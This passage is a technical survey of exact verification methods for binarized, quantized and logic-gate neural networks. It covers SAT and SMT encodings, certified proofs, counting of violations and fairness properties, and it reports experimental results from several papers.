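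Because the formulas are large, Narodytska and colleagues also tried a counterexample-guided search, which splits the formula after the first block. The first part describes the allowed images and the first block, and the second part describes the rest of the network. The solver finds a solution of the first part, which fixes the bits that the first block outputs, and then checks whether those bits can lead to a misclassification. If they can, the image is a counterexample. If not, the solver identifies a subset of the bits whose values already rule out a misclassification, and the search adds a clause to the first part to exclude that combination of values. If the first block outputs 200 bits and the subset has 20, this clause excludes 2¹⁸⁰ bit patterns. When the first part has no solutions left, the network is robust around the original image.

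The experiments used networks with four internal blocks, one with 200 neurons and three with 100. They classified MNIST digits with 95.7% accuracy, rotated digits with 71%, and digits on photographic backgrounds with 70%. Two extra layers at the input reduced each grey pixel to one bit, so a small change to an image could affect the output only if it moved a pixel across its threshold.

For each dataset, Narodytska and colleagues took 200 correctly classified images, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3 or 5, and set a time limit of 300 seconds. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The table gives the number of images for which each method found a counterexample or proved robustness when pixel values could change by up to 1.

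| Dataset | SAT solver | counterexample-guided search | integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| rotated digits | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| digits on backgrounds | 191 | 191 | 143 |

The guided search was faster on average than the plain SAT solver on all three datasets, though each average covers only the images that the method solved. On the digits with backgrounds, the SAT solver proved robustness for 138 of the 200 images when pixels could change by 1, and for 3 when they could change by up to 5.

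### A solver with counting built in

A solver can also count without helper variables. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the SAT solver MiniSat to accept counting constraints alongside clauses. The resulting solver, MiniSatCS, tracks how many statements in each constraint are already true or false, and uses this to infer a neuron's output from its inputs or its remaining inputs from its output. In the example neuron, if x₁ and x₃ are true, the neuron must fire. If the neuron has to fire and x₁ is false, then x₂ must be false and x₃ true. On one large MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average, while MiniSat with the counter clauses took 226 seconds.

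Changes to training had an even larger effect. An input with weight 0 drops out of the count, so Jia and Rinard wanted networks with many zero weights. The usual method sets small weights to zero, but it kept most of the weights in the convolutional layers. Their method, BinMask, learns which weights to remove separately from the signs of the others. On a small MNIST network, both methods removed just over 80% of all weights, but BinMask removed 91% of those in the first layer, compared with 16% for the usual method. The mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

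For larger networks, Jia and Rinard also penalized high thresholds during training. On a large MNIST network, this reduced the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17%. They point out that a neuron's output becomes more predictable as its threshold moves away from half the number of inputs. So some of the speedup comes from using a simpler network, which is much less accurate on harder images.

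Their networks also round each input pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, which they set slightly larger than twice the largest allowed change. For MNIST, with brightness from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.3, the step was 0.61. A pixel's allowed values then span at most 0.6, so they include at most one point where the rounded value changes, and one true/false variable per pixel covers the whole range. This leaves no gaps like those in a grid search, because the network rounds all values between two such points to the same number.

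Jia and Rinard compared their results with those Xiao and colleagues reported for real-valued networks of the same two architectures. Verifiable accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. In each cell, the binarized network comes first and the real-valued one second.

| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Verifiable accuracy (%) | Mean time per image (s) |
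|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.4 / 98.7 | 89.3 / 94.3 | 0.016 / 5.5 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.5 / 99.0 | 91.7 / 95.6 | 0.11 / 157 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.3 / 97.3 | 66.4 / 80.7 | 0.015 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.4 / 97.5 | 77.6 / 59.6 | 0.12 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.6 / 61.1 | 26.1 / 45.9 | 0.027 / 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.4 / 61.4 | 30.5 / 41.4 | 0.18 / 366 |
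| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.8 / 40.5 | 18.9 / 20.3 | 0.033 / 61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.0 / 42.8 | 22.6 / 19.8 | 0.18 / 422 |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks than for the real-valued ones, including the time to build the formula. These factors are approximate because the real-valued timings come from the earlier publication, but differences in hardware could hardly explain speedups this large. The real-valued networks had higher verifiable accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by nearly 20 percentage points in one of them, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the accuracy comparable in most cases. The real-valued networks did worse only when they were large and the changes were stronger. In those comparisons, their verifier ran out of time on 24% of the MNIST images and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

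MiniSatCS finished on every image, so its results also show how often an attack can miss a counterexample. On the small MNIST network with changes of up to 0.3, a standard gradient-based attack failed to change the classification of 80.7% of the images. Only 66.4% were actually robust, so the attack missed an existing counterexample for about one image in seven.

These speeds depend on training the network with the solver in mind. Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that deciding whether a binarized network can produce a chosen output is, in the worst case, as hard as the SAT problem.

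### Proofs that a second program can check

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests verifiers for bugs. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas as ReLU networks, so the correct verdicts are known in advance. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier but cannot confirm its answer on a new problem. Confirming such an answer requires a checkable proof, which MiniSatCS cannot produce because the usual proof formats have no steps for counting constraints.

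Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, add such steps. Their solver handles clauses, counting constraints and parity constraints, which require an odd number of statements to be true. Whenever it relies on a counting constraint to resolve a contradiction, it records a clause that follows from that constraint. Their worked example contains the neuron from above, with x₄ as its output:

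- x₁ ∨ ¬x₂
- ¬x₁ ∨ x₃
- ¬x₄
- x₄ ⟺ at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true
- an odd number of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are true

The proof that these five constraints have no common solution runs as follows:

1. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃. The neuron does not fire, so x₁ and x₃ cannot both be true.
2. x₂ ∨ ¬x₃. For the same reason, ¬x₂ and x₃ cannot both be true.
3. ¬x₃. If x₃ were true, steps 1 and 2 would make x₁ false and x₂ true, which contradicts x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.
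4. ¬x₁, from step 3 and ¬x₁ ∨ x₃.
5. ¬x₂, from step 4 and x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.
6. x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃. If all three were false, exactly two of the parity constraint's statements would be true.
7. The empty clause, from steps 3 to 6.

To check a step such as the first, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, so that x₁ and x₃ are both true. Two true statements would make the neuron fire, which contradicts x₄ being false, so the checker accepts the clause. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct down to its machine code, but a developer still has to trust the program that translated the trained weights into the formula.

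They tested the system on 960 robustness problems, of which 125 had no counterexample. The solver settled all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 within the 500-second limit. A leading SAT solver working with ordinary clauses produced 77 confirmed proofs. Another solver, which handles linear constraints over true/false variables, settled 123 problems, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time.

The checks also exposed a bug in the new solver. When an output was false, the solver reversed the statements in the constraint but did not update its records of which changes to watch for, so it drew wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues say conventional testing would not easily have found this error.

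### Counting the inputs that violate a property

In the same benchmark, 835 of the 960 problems had at least one counterexample. The label "not robust" does not distinguish a network that misclassifies one input in a billion from one that misclassifies a quarter of them. A model counter counts a formula's solutions. If each solution corresponds to a different input, this count is the number of violations.

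Listing all solutions is often impossible, so Yang and colleagues estimate their number. Their counter adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. For example, 40 solutions after 12 constraints give an estimate of 163,840. Under the settings in their experiments, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

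A separate checker confirms every listed solution and the proof that no others remain. The system produced fully certified counts for 827 of the 960 problems within 5,000 seconds. The same method with ordinary clauses did so for 41, mainly because its certificates had to record the value of every helper variable in every solution.

In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count violations in fixed-point networks. For each neuron in turn, their tool, VerQ2, considers three cases: the value is at or below the lower limit, at or above the upper limit, or in between. It drops combinations of cases that no input can produce. For those that remain, an SMT solver repeatedly finds and excludes a misclassified input until none are left. N neurons can give up to 3ᴺ combinations, but in practice there are far fewer.

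VerQ2 models the network's rounding exactly. In the 8-bit format with 4 fractional bits, a product has 8 fractional bits before rounding. If the integer e represents the unrounded sum, the rounded value is n exactly when 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8.

In one example, two networks detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. For one patient, two measurements could each take 33 values, giving a region of 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of them and network B misclassified 273. Over eleven such regions, however, B was more robust. It classified 95.4% of inputs correctly on average, compared with 90.4% for A. In the worst region, B classified 74.9% correctly, and A only 42.7%.

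In a larger test, VerQ2 analysed 160 regions for networks with at most 70 hidden neurons. It obtained exact counts of misclassified inputs for 119 regions, usually in about a minute each, whereas trying every input would have taken about a day. For the other 41, it found only a lower bound. One region contained 2,951,578,112 inputs, of which exactly 374 were misclassified. A million random samples from that region would miss all 374 about seven times in eight. A low count still offers little protection against an attacker who can search for misclassified inputs, and it does not show how likely they are to occur in use.

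### What the exactness covers

These encodings represent the binarized network exactly, but the resulting proofs do not cover a full-precision network it was derived from. A developer who relies on such a proof therefore has to deploy the binarized network. Training typically stores a real number for each weight and uses its sign as the binary weight. Suppose the example neuron's real weights are 0.9, −0.1 and 0.2. For x₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = +1, the binarized sum is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and the neuron fires. With the real weights, the sum is −0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the neuron does not fire.

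The device also has to use the same thresholds as the formula. If its software computes batch normalization in floating point, rounding can change the output of a neuron whose bound lies extremely close to a whole number. Storing the whole-number thresholds on the device removes this risk.

In Jia and Rinard's comparison, the binarized networks were less accurate than the real-valued ones by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points on MNIST and 2.7 to 14.5 points on CIFAR-10. The training methods also differed, so binarization is not the only cause. Networks with several bits per value can lose less accuracy, but their formulas need circuits for addition and multiplication.

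### Networks made of logic gates

Recent work also replaces the counting neurons with logic gates. In a logic gate network, each neuron has two inputs and computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of them, such as AND or XOR. Gradient-based training needs smooth functions, so each gate starts as a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16 (*Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, 2026). After training, the gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.

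A gate needs at most four clauses, one for each combination of its two inputs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoding to check properties of all pairs of inputs, whereas most robustness proofs cover only the neighborhood of one sample. Its fairness property requires that if the network is sufficiently confident about one person, it gives the same answer for anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each input in the pair. It still has to count at the output, because a class's score is the number of its output gates that are 1. The formula resolves ties in favor of the class with the higher index, and the device running the network has to do the same.

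The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified people in datasets on income, credit, law school and criminal justice. For each network, a SAT solver searched for the lowest confidence level at which the property held. The solver finished within eight hours for almost all networks, except the larger ones for the credit data. Adding output gates slowed it much more than adding gates in earlier layers.

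Kresse and colleagues also checked whether any input reaches the confidence level they found. In some robustness tests on the income data, none did, so the property held only because it applied to no input.

Developers already train logic gate networks much larger than those in the fairness proofs, which have at most 900 gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports networks with up to 256,000 gates. Its 8,000-gate networks reached about 44% or 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on how training chose the connections. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main obstacles to larger networks as vanishing gradients, the amount of computation training requires, and errors from the final choice of gates. Its new description of a gate makes the model four times smaller during training and reduces the number of training steps by a factor of 8.5.

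Fixing each gate to a single function can change the network considerably. In *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025), this step reduced a baseline network's accuracy from 90.7% to 87.5%, and from 74.3% to 55.7% with a less suitable training setting. A SAT proof applies to the network after this step, so a developer has to measure that network's accuracy too.

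## An image classifier in 6- to 10-bit arithmetic

Chips in phones, cameras and cars often run networks whose numbers have about 8 bits. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which Tesla designed to run 8-bit networks. With so few bits, rounding changes a network's values far more than in 32-bit floating point, but a bit-vector formula can still describe every operation exactly.

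Giacobbe and colleagues introduced what they call the first complete verification method for quantized neural networks, and tested it on a classifier of MNIST digits. The classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU-7 neurons, and 10 outputs, or 890 neurons in total. They trained it in floating point, where it classified 94.7% of the test images correctly, and then rounded its weights and biases to 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 bits. These five versions have 2 to 6 bits after the binary point, and all of them keep the pixels at their original 8 bits.

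### From real weights to a bit-vector formula

Let F be the number of fractional bits. The quantized network stores a real number a as an integer ā close to 2ᶠa, so with F = 2 the weight 0.75 becomes 3. A product of two stored numbers contains the factor 2ᶠ twice. The network therefore divides the sum of products by 2ᶠ before it adds the bias:

x̄ᵢ = ReLU-M(b̄ᵢ + int(2⁻ᶠ(w̄ᵢ₁x̄₁ + … + w̄ᵢₖx̄ₖ))), with M = 2ᶠN.

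Here N is the cap of the original activation function, and int drops the fractional part. The bit-vector formula has three parts for each neuron, which introduce the variables s, t and x̄:

- s = w̄₁x̄₁ + … + w̄ₖx̄ₖ
- t = b̄ + ashr(s, F)
- x̄ = ite(sign(t), 0, ite(t ≥ M, M, t))

The operation ashr, an arithmetic right shift, moves the bits F places to the right and fills the gap with copies of the sign bit. The expression ite(a, b, c) means "if a then b, else c".

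For example, a neuron with F = 2, weights 0.75 and −0.5, and bias 0.25 has the stored integers 3, −2 and 1, and its ReLU-7 is capped at M = 28. The table shows the formula applied to two pairs of stored inputs.

| Step | inputs 5 and 2 | inputs 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum s | 11 | −2 |
| shifted by 2 places | 2 | −1 |
| plus the bias, t | 3 | 0 |
| clamped between 0 and 28 | 3 | 0 |
| as a real number | 0.75 | 0 |
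| idealized neuron | 0.9375 | 0.125 |

In the last column, the update rule and the formula also differ slightly. The update rule drops the fraction of −2/4 to give 0, so the neuron would output 1, which stands for 0.25. The formula uses an arithmetic shift, which rounds down to −1, so the neuron outputs 0. Giacobbe and colleagues treat the two operations as the same, but they differ for negative sums. Proofs that use the formula therefore apply to devices that shift, not to those that round towards zero. Henzinger and colleagues later removed the ambiguity by defining the operation as rounding down.

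The robustness formula does not count a tie as an attack, which makes ties a risk. Ties are much more likely at 6 bits, where every score is a multiple of 1/4, than in floating point.

### Long sums without overflow

The weighted sum needs more bits than the numbers in it. The product of two B-bit numbers fits into 2B bits, and adding k products takes at most ⌈log₂ k⌉ more, so Giacobbe and colleagues give the sum 2B + ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits. For 784 pixels and 8-bit weights, that is 16 + 10 = 26 bits, matching the direct calculation for such a layer. The second hidden layer of the 6-bit network has 64 inputs per neuron and needs 12 + 6 = 18 bits. Since nothing overflows, the shift is the only operation in a layer that loses precision.

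A device usually computes the sum by adding one product after another to a single register. Translated directly, this becomes a chain of adders:

((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₃x₃) + w₄x₄.

In a neuron with 784 inputs, the first product passes through 783 adders before it reaches the shift. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and continue until single products remain. For four products this gives

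(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + (w₃x₃ + w₄x₄).

The balanced tree still contains 783 adders for 784 inputs, but no product passes through more than 10 of them. Integer addition without overflow gives the same result in any order, so the formula still describes the device exactly. The only reason to prefer the tree is that solvers finished sooner with it in practice.

### Robust at one and three bits, but not at two

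A property verified on the idealized network, or on a version with many bits, can fail on a version with fewer bits. Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a seven-neuron network that has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The bottom output repeats the input. The top output does not depend on the input, because its row of neurons starts from the constant 1/2 and applies four fixed steps to it. All weights and biases are multiples of 1/2, so even the version with one fractional bit stores them exactly, and only the intermediate results need rounding.

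| Step | idealized, and 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| times 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| times −1, plus 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| times 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| times 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With one fractional bit, 3/4 rounds down to 1/2. The next step subtracts this value from 1, so the result is too high. With two fractional bits, 3/4 needs no rounding, but the later value 3/8 rounds down to 1/4. No subtraction follows, so the final score is too low.

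The sample 3/2 belongs to the top class. If the input can range from 1/2 to 5/2, the bottom score never exceeds 5/2, so the classification never changes when the top score is 3 or 4. With two fractional bits, the top score is only 2, and the input 5/2 changes the classification. The network is therefore robust with one or three fractional bits but vulnerable with two.

Vulnerability can appear and disappear in the same way. Suppose the sample 9/2, which belongs to the bottom class, can be changed to any input from 5/2 to 13/2. With two fractional bits, the network is robust because the lowest bottom score, 5/2, exceeds the top score of 2. The versions with one and three fractional bits both have attacks, but not always the same ones. The input 7/2 is an attack with one fractional bit, where the top score is 4, but not with three, where the top score is 3.

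Rounding to the nearest value does not prevent any of this. The number 5/16 can round to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 at one, two and three fractional bits, so the rounded value falls and then rises as precision increases.

The score rule explains the failure. Under this rule, a classification carries over to a second network if its margin exceeds 2d, where d is the largest difference in any score between the two networks. At the input 5/2, the idealized network has a margin of 3 − 5/2 = 1/2. Rounding to two fractional bits shifts the top score by 1, so d is 1 and the rule would require a margin above 2. A "robust" verdict shows only that the margin is never negative, which is not enough to satisfy the rule.

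### Running times on 300 digits

For the digit classifier, Giacobbe and colleagues checked the first 300 test images. Each pixel could change by up to 1 in the first 200 images and by up to 2 in the other 100. Each problem had a 16-hour limit, and 14 solvers ran in parallel on one 14-core machine.

Of the four SMT solvers they tried, only Boolector coped with the formulas. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time on the 6-bit network and CVC4 ran out of memory, whichever way the sums were arranged. With the chain of adders, Boolector needed a median of 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits and timed out on everything larger. The balanced tree gave these medians:

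| Bits | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

The rearrangement made the solver about eleven times faster at 6 bits and made the other four precisions feasible. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the time as roughly doubling with each bit. The average growth is slightly higher, at about 2.3 times per bit. The median time increases fivefold from 6 to 7 bits, then by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 with each further bit.

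Another test used a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and an accuracy of 98.56%. At 6 bits, the solver proved robustness for 99% of the tested images in a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every problem timed out. The limit for this method was therefore around one or two thousand neurons, with very few bits each.

### How often the idealized verdict is wrong

To measure how often verdicts carry over, Giacobbe and colleagues ran Reluplex, a verifier for idealized ReLU networks, on the same images. Reluplex does not accept ReLU-N, so they replaced each capped neuron by two ordinary ones, using

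ReLU-N(z) = ReLU(N − ReLU(N − z)).

At least one method ran out of time on 56 of the 300 images. The table covers the other 244, and each entry is a percentage of those. A missed attack means the idealized network is robust but the quantized one is not, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| Bits | Both robust | Missed attack | False alarm | Both vulnerable | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
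| 6 | 66.4 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| 7 | 84.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| 9 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 94.3 | 91.4 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 95.5 | 91.4 |

The 25.0% at 6 bits, or 61 of the 244 images, probably overstates the danger. At that precision the network classifies 179 images correctly and is robust on 170. If robust accuracy counts only correctly classified images, as its name suggests, only nine correctly classified images can be attacked. At least 52 of the 61 missed attacks would then involve images that the 6-bit network misclassifies even with no pixel changed, and an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed those errors.

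The 7-bit network is a better warning because its accuracy of 91.8% looks acceptable, yet the idealized verdict missed attacks on 16 images. At 9 and 10 bits, one missed attack and one false alarm remain. That error rate is low for a statistical estimate of robustness, but a proof should have no exceptions.

Some attacks on the idealized network failed on the quantized one, even for images where both networks were vulnerable. The failure rate was 6% at 7 bits and 20% at 9 and 10 bits. About 20 images were vulnerable in both the idealized and the 10-bit network, so the 20% at 10 bits is roughly four attacks.

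Like the seven-neuron example, the trained classifier behaved non-monotonically as the word length changed. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, and others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8. Accuracy passed 90% at 7 bits, but robust accuracy did not pass 90% until 9 bits, so a developer who chooses the word length by accuracy alone may choose one that is too short.

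Searching for attacks directly on the quantized network avoids the transfer problem, but it cannot prove that no attack exists. Giacobbe and colleagues tested a gradient-based attack designed for quantized networks. At 10 bits it succeeded on every vulnerable image, but at 7 bits it missed more than a tenth of them, or 1.6% of all images. The attack may have done worse at low precision because gradients describe smooth changes, while a coarsely rounded network's output changes in jumps.

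### Predicted grades for two students who differ only in gender

The same encoding can compare two runs of one network. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict maths scores, from 0 to 100, using data from 1,000 students. The features include gender, the parents' education, the lunch plan and whether the student took a preparation course. In the data, female students averaged 63.63 and male students 68.73.

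The formula contains two copies of the network. Their inputs s and t must agree in every feature except gender, and the solver looks for a pair of such "twins" with

|f(s) − f(t)| > β.

If the solver finds a pair, it runs again with a larger β. The first β without a solution bounds how much gender can change any student's predicted score.

| Bits | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error on test data | 4.46 | 4.14 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.59 |
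| Bound on the gender gap | 22 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Even at 10 bits, the bound is about three times the average difference in the data. Reducing the precision to 6 bits raised the bound from 15 to 22 points but hardly changed the average error, so a developer who looked only at the error would have missed the increase. Unlike robustness, the gap never shrank when bits were removed, but this is one network, and others may not follow the same pattern.

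All the features are discrete, and those listed have few possible values, so running the network on every pair of twins would probably have produced the same bounds much faster. The experiment mainly shows that the encoding can express such properties, which matters when there are too many inputs to test one by one.

### Removing work before the solver starts

In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues tried to make these formulas easier to solve. They also proved that verification with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, so part of the difficulty is unavoidable. But the 2020 encoding also made the solver check cases that could never occur, and a quick preliminary analysis can remove many of them.

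The analysis computes an interval for every neuron, starting from the allowed pixel values. Consider a neuron with the output

y = clamp(⌊(3x₁ − 2x₂ + b)/2⌋, 0, 15),

where the brackets mean rounding down and clamp cuts the value off below 0 and above 15. If x₁ lies between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 3, then 3x₁ − 2x₂ lies between 12 − 6 = 6 and 18 − 2 = 16. For b = 4 the sum lies between 10 and 20, and half of it, rounded down, between 5 and 10.

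Intervals are imprecise because they ignore that two neurons may depend on the same pixel. More precise methods for idealized networks bound the activation function with straight lines. Henzinger and colleagues chose intervals because a quantized activation function rises in steps, which lines fit less well, and because its cap stops the intervals from growing without limit from layer to layer.

**Dead branches.** The formula for ReLU-N contains two if-then-else tests, and each makes the solver consider alternatives. The interval often settles one or both. For the example neuron, the result depends on the bias:

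| Bias b | Value before clamping | What remains of the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −7 to −2 | y = 0 |
| −8 | −1 to 4 | only the test against 0 |
| 4 | 5 to 10 | nothing, y is the value itself |
| 20 | 13 to 18 | only the test against 15 |
| 40 | 23 to 28 | y = 15 |

If the interval reaches below 0 and above 15, both tests stay. The method removes only branches that no allowed input can take, so the formula keeps the same solutions. An interval wider than necessary leaves a superfluous test in the formula, which adds solving time but cannot make the verdict wrong.

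In one line of the paper, the value passes unchanged if its upper bound is at least 0 and its lower bound is at most the cap. This must be a misprint, since it would also cover a value that can range from −7 to 20, which needs both tests. The correct condition is a lower bound of at least 0 and an upper bound no higher than the cap.

**Minimal word lengths.** A signed variable between lb and ub needs only

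1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1)

bits, rounded up. The sum between 10 and 20 in the example needs 1 + log₂ 21, or 6 bits. The general rule, which Henzinger and colleagues write as 2k + log₂ n + 1 for n inputs of k bits, allots 10 bits to a sum of two 4-bit products. The interval guarantees that 6 bits are enough.

**Shared multiplications.** A neuron sends its value to every neuron of the next layer, each time with a different weight. If two of the weights are 3 and 6, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it one place to the left to get 6x. With few bits, many weights are also equal and can share a product. In the 6-bit digit classifier, each pixel feeds 64 neurons, and a 6-bit weight has 64 possible values. If each weight were equally likely to take any of these values, a pixel would need about 41 different products instead of 64. The method sorts the weights of each neuron and looks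 for the simplest way to build each product from the previous ones.

### Which of the changes mattered

Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit classifier with the same layer sizes as the earlier one and 52,650 parameters. They used quantization-aware training instead of rounding the network afterwards. The baseline was the 2020 balanced encoding in Boolector, run once with the SAT solver Lingeling and once with the newer CaDiCaL. Their own encoding also used CaDiCaL. The table gives the number of MNIST problems solved, with percentages in brackets.

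| Largest change per pixel | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | New encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 (63.6%) | 92 (92.9%) | 99 (100%) |
| 2 | 0 | 20 (20.2%) | 94 (94.9%) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (2.1%) | 71 (74.0%) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 (1.0%) | 54 (55.7%) |

Changing only the SAT solver helped considerably at radius 1, but not enough at larger radii. At radius 2, the new encoding raised the share of solved problems from 20.2% to 94.9%. The median time per solved problem fell from 2,798 seconds with CaDiCaL to 5 seconds. This comparison understates the speedup, because the baseline's median covers mostly easy problems. The success rate still drops as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows many more images and widens the intervals, leaving fewer dead branches.

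The problems were harder on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, but the new encoding again solved more of them than the baselines. It solved 81.1% at radius 2 and 40.9% at radius 4, while the better baseline solved 7.8% at radius 2 and none at radius 4.

To find out which technique was responsible, Henzinger and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with one of them switched off at a time.

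| Version | Problems solved | Total time on solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| everything switched on | 318 (81.3%) | 7.9 h |
| without shared multiplications | 316 (80.8%) | 7.7 h |
| without minimal word lengths | 315 (80.6%) | 5.1 h |
| without dead-branch removal | 88 (22.5%) | 83.2 h |
| without interval analysis | 107 (27.4%) | 126.0 h |

Nearly all of the gain comes from removing dead branches. The solver solved two fewer problems without shared multiplications and three fewer without minimal word lengths. The total time excludes unsolved problems, so the shorter total in the third row doesn't show that longer words are faster, because the three problems missing from it may have been slow.

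The last two rows support the same conclusion. Switching off the interval analysis disables dead-branch removal and minimal word lengths, leaving only the shared multiplications. This version solved 107 problems, compared with 115 for the baseline with CaDiCaL. Adding minimal word lengths but leaving the dead branches in reduced the number to 88. Neither technique seems to help on its own.

Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the reason is how Boolector works. It starts with a local search, which changes a candidate solution step by step, and bit-blasts only if this fails. *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* cites speedups from local search of up to 1,000 times over bit-blasting alone. Sharing products and trimming words ties more variables to one another, which may hinder such a search. However, this explanation does not cover robust images, because local search can find an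 attack but cannot prove that none exists, so the solver has to bit-blast anyway. Shorter words may help the SAT solver little because it soon derives that the surplus top bits are copies of the sign bit.

### Quantized networks and bit-vector solvers in 2025 and 2026

General bit-vector solvers now perform very well on ordinary problems. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), from the annual contest for SMT solvers, cover 10,703 bit-vector problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. A version of Bitwuzla, the successor to Boolector, solved 10,523 of them with no wrong answers. Some problems are still hard. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Parallel Track* (2025), the best entry solved 27 of 46 problems under the same time limit. Most such problems do not come from neural networks, so these results give little indication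 of how large a quantized network a current solver could handle.

Researchers who work on quantized networks still regard exact methods as slow. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes both SMT solving and the main alternative, integer programming, as computationally demanding and hard to scale. It instead bounds the difference between the idealized and the quantized network's outputs, which is the d used in the score rule.

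The method represents a layer's possible values as a zonotope, a set in which each value is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If two neurons have the values 2 + e and 3 + e, the zonotope preserves the fact that they always differ by exactly 1. Separate intervals for the two neurons, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, would allow any difference from −1 to 3.

Rounding and clamping do not fit this form, so Debbas and colleagues enclose both operations together between two parallel lines. Suppose that x lies between −4.5 and 4, and that the neuron rounds it to the nearest whole number and replaces negative results by 0. The output y then satisfies

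0.5x − 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 2.25.

At x = −4.5 the upper line gives 0, the neuron's actual output, and at x = 3.5 it gives 4, the value after rounding up. The lower line touches the staircase at x = 0.5. Debbas and colleagues prove that their lines always enclose the function and that no narrower strip would enclose it. Treating rounding and clamping separately would introduce two new unknowns per neuron instead of one.

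They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. They compared it with the symbolic analysis of QEBVerif, an earlier tool for the same task. For the two smallest input regions, a version with extra linear constraints produced error bounds that were 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's on average, in 65–80% less time. For larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were tighter. The version without the extra constraints was about 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average but gave somewhat looser bounds.

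These networks are smaller than the digit classifier of 2021, at least in parameters. Verifiers for idealized networks are tested on much larger ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the digit classifier, although some of the problems for it let only a single pixel change. Their overview lists no multi-bit integer networks. The closest entries are three binarized traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, so the competition does not show how well current tools handle 8-bit arithmetic.

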